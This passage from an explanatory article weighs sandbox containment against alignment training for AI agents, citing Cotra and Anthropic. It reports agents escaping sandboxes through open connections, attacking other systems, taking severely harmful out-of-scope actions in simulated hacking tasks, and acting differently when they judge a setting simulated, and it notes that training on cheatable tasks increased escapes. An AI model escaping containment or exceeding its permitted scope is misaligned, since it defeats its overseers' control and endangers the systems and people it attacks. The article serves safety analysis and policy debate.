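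Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a proof or an assurance case for a sandbox. A laboratory could comply with both and still run a package server that forwards anything an agent sends it.

### How far to rely on containment

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle". Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and that, if they have the same motives as the agents in July, they will try their hardest to find holes in whatever the laboratory has built.

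Anthropic was more hopeful at the end of July. It expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter monitoring and controls, together with continued work on alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend), could overcome this kind of risk. It gave four reasons:

- It had found the incidents through its own review.
- Its models had used an open connection and hadn't exploited a new flaw to escape.
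- The cause was closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.
- Its newest model had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

By September, three of these reasons looked much weaker. The review had missed an incident, and Anthropic no longer thought that the failure was mainly operational. The newest model's decision to stop may also have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from different points in the transcript. The remaining reason, that the models went through an open connection, still suggests that closing such connections would help. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But this gives little reassurance about agents that have to break through a barrier, as OpenAI's did.

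Cotra and Anthropic disagree less than the two quotations suggest. Cotra objects to relying on sandboxes alone, and Anthropic now describes secure infrastructure as "only one of several necessary layers of defense". The main uncertainties are how soon agents will be able to escape their sandboxes and how far training can reduce their tendency to try.

The evidence mostly favours Cotra on the first question, as the defeat of AISI's hardest test network suggests. Formal verification is a partial exception, since a proof about the gateway's filter holds however capable the agent becomes. But a more capable agent is more likely to find a false assumption behind the proof.

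Training changes how often agents try to escape containment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that it was possible to cheat on. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

Training in the other direction also helps, but not nearly enough to replace containment. Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents in a simulated hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better in a real system. But they might also mistake a real system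 for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

Alignment also competes with other things that laboratories want from a model. Anthropic had early versions of training tasks that taught models to accept failure when legitimately blocked. It left these tasks out of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake, and later found that a broader set of such tasks substantially reduced the biased reasoning behind the worst incident.

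The same pressure applies to containment, because closing a connection makes an agent less useful and pausing a test delays work. Cotra proposes "rules of the road" that everybody agrees on and someone enforces uniformly. Anthropic likewise wants a verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. Common rules would make it easier for a laboratory to stop and check its sandboxes, because its competitors would have to do the same.
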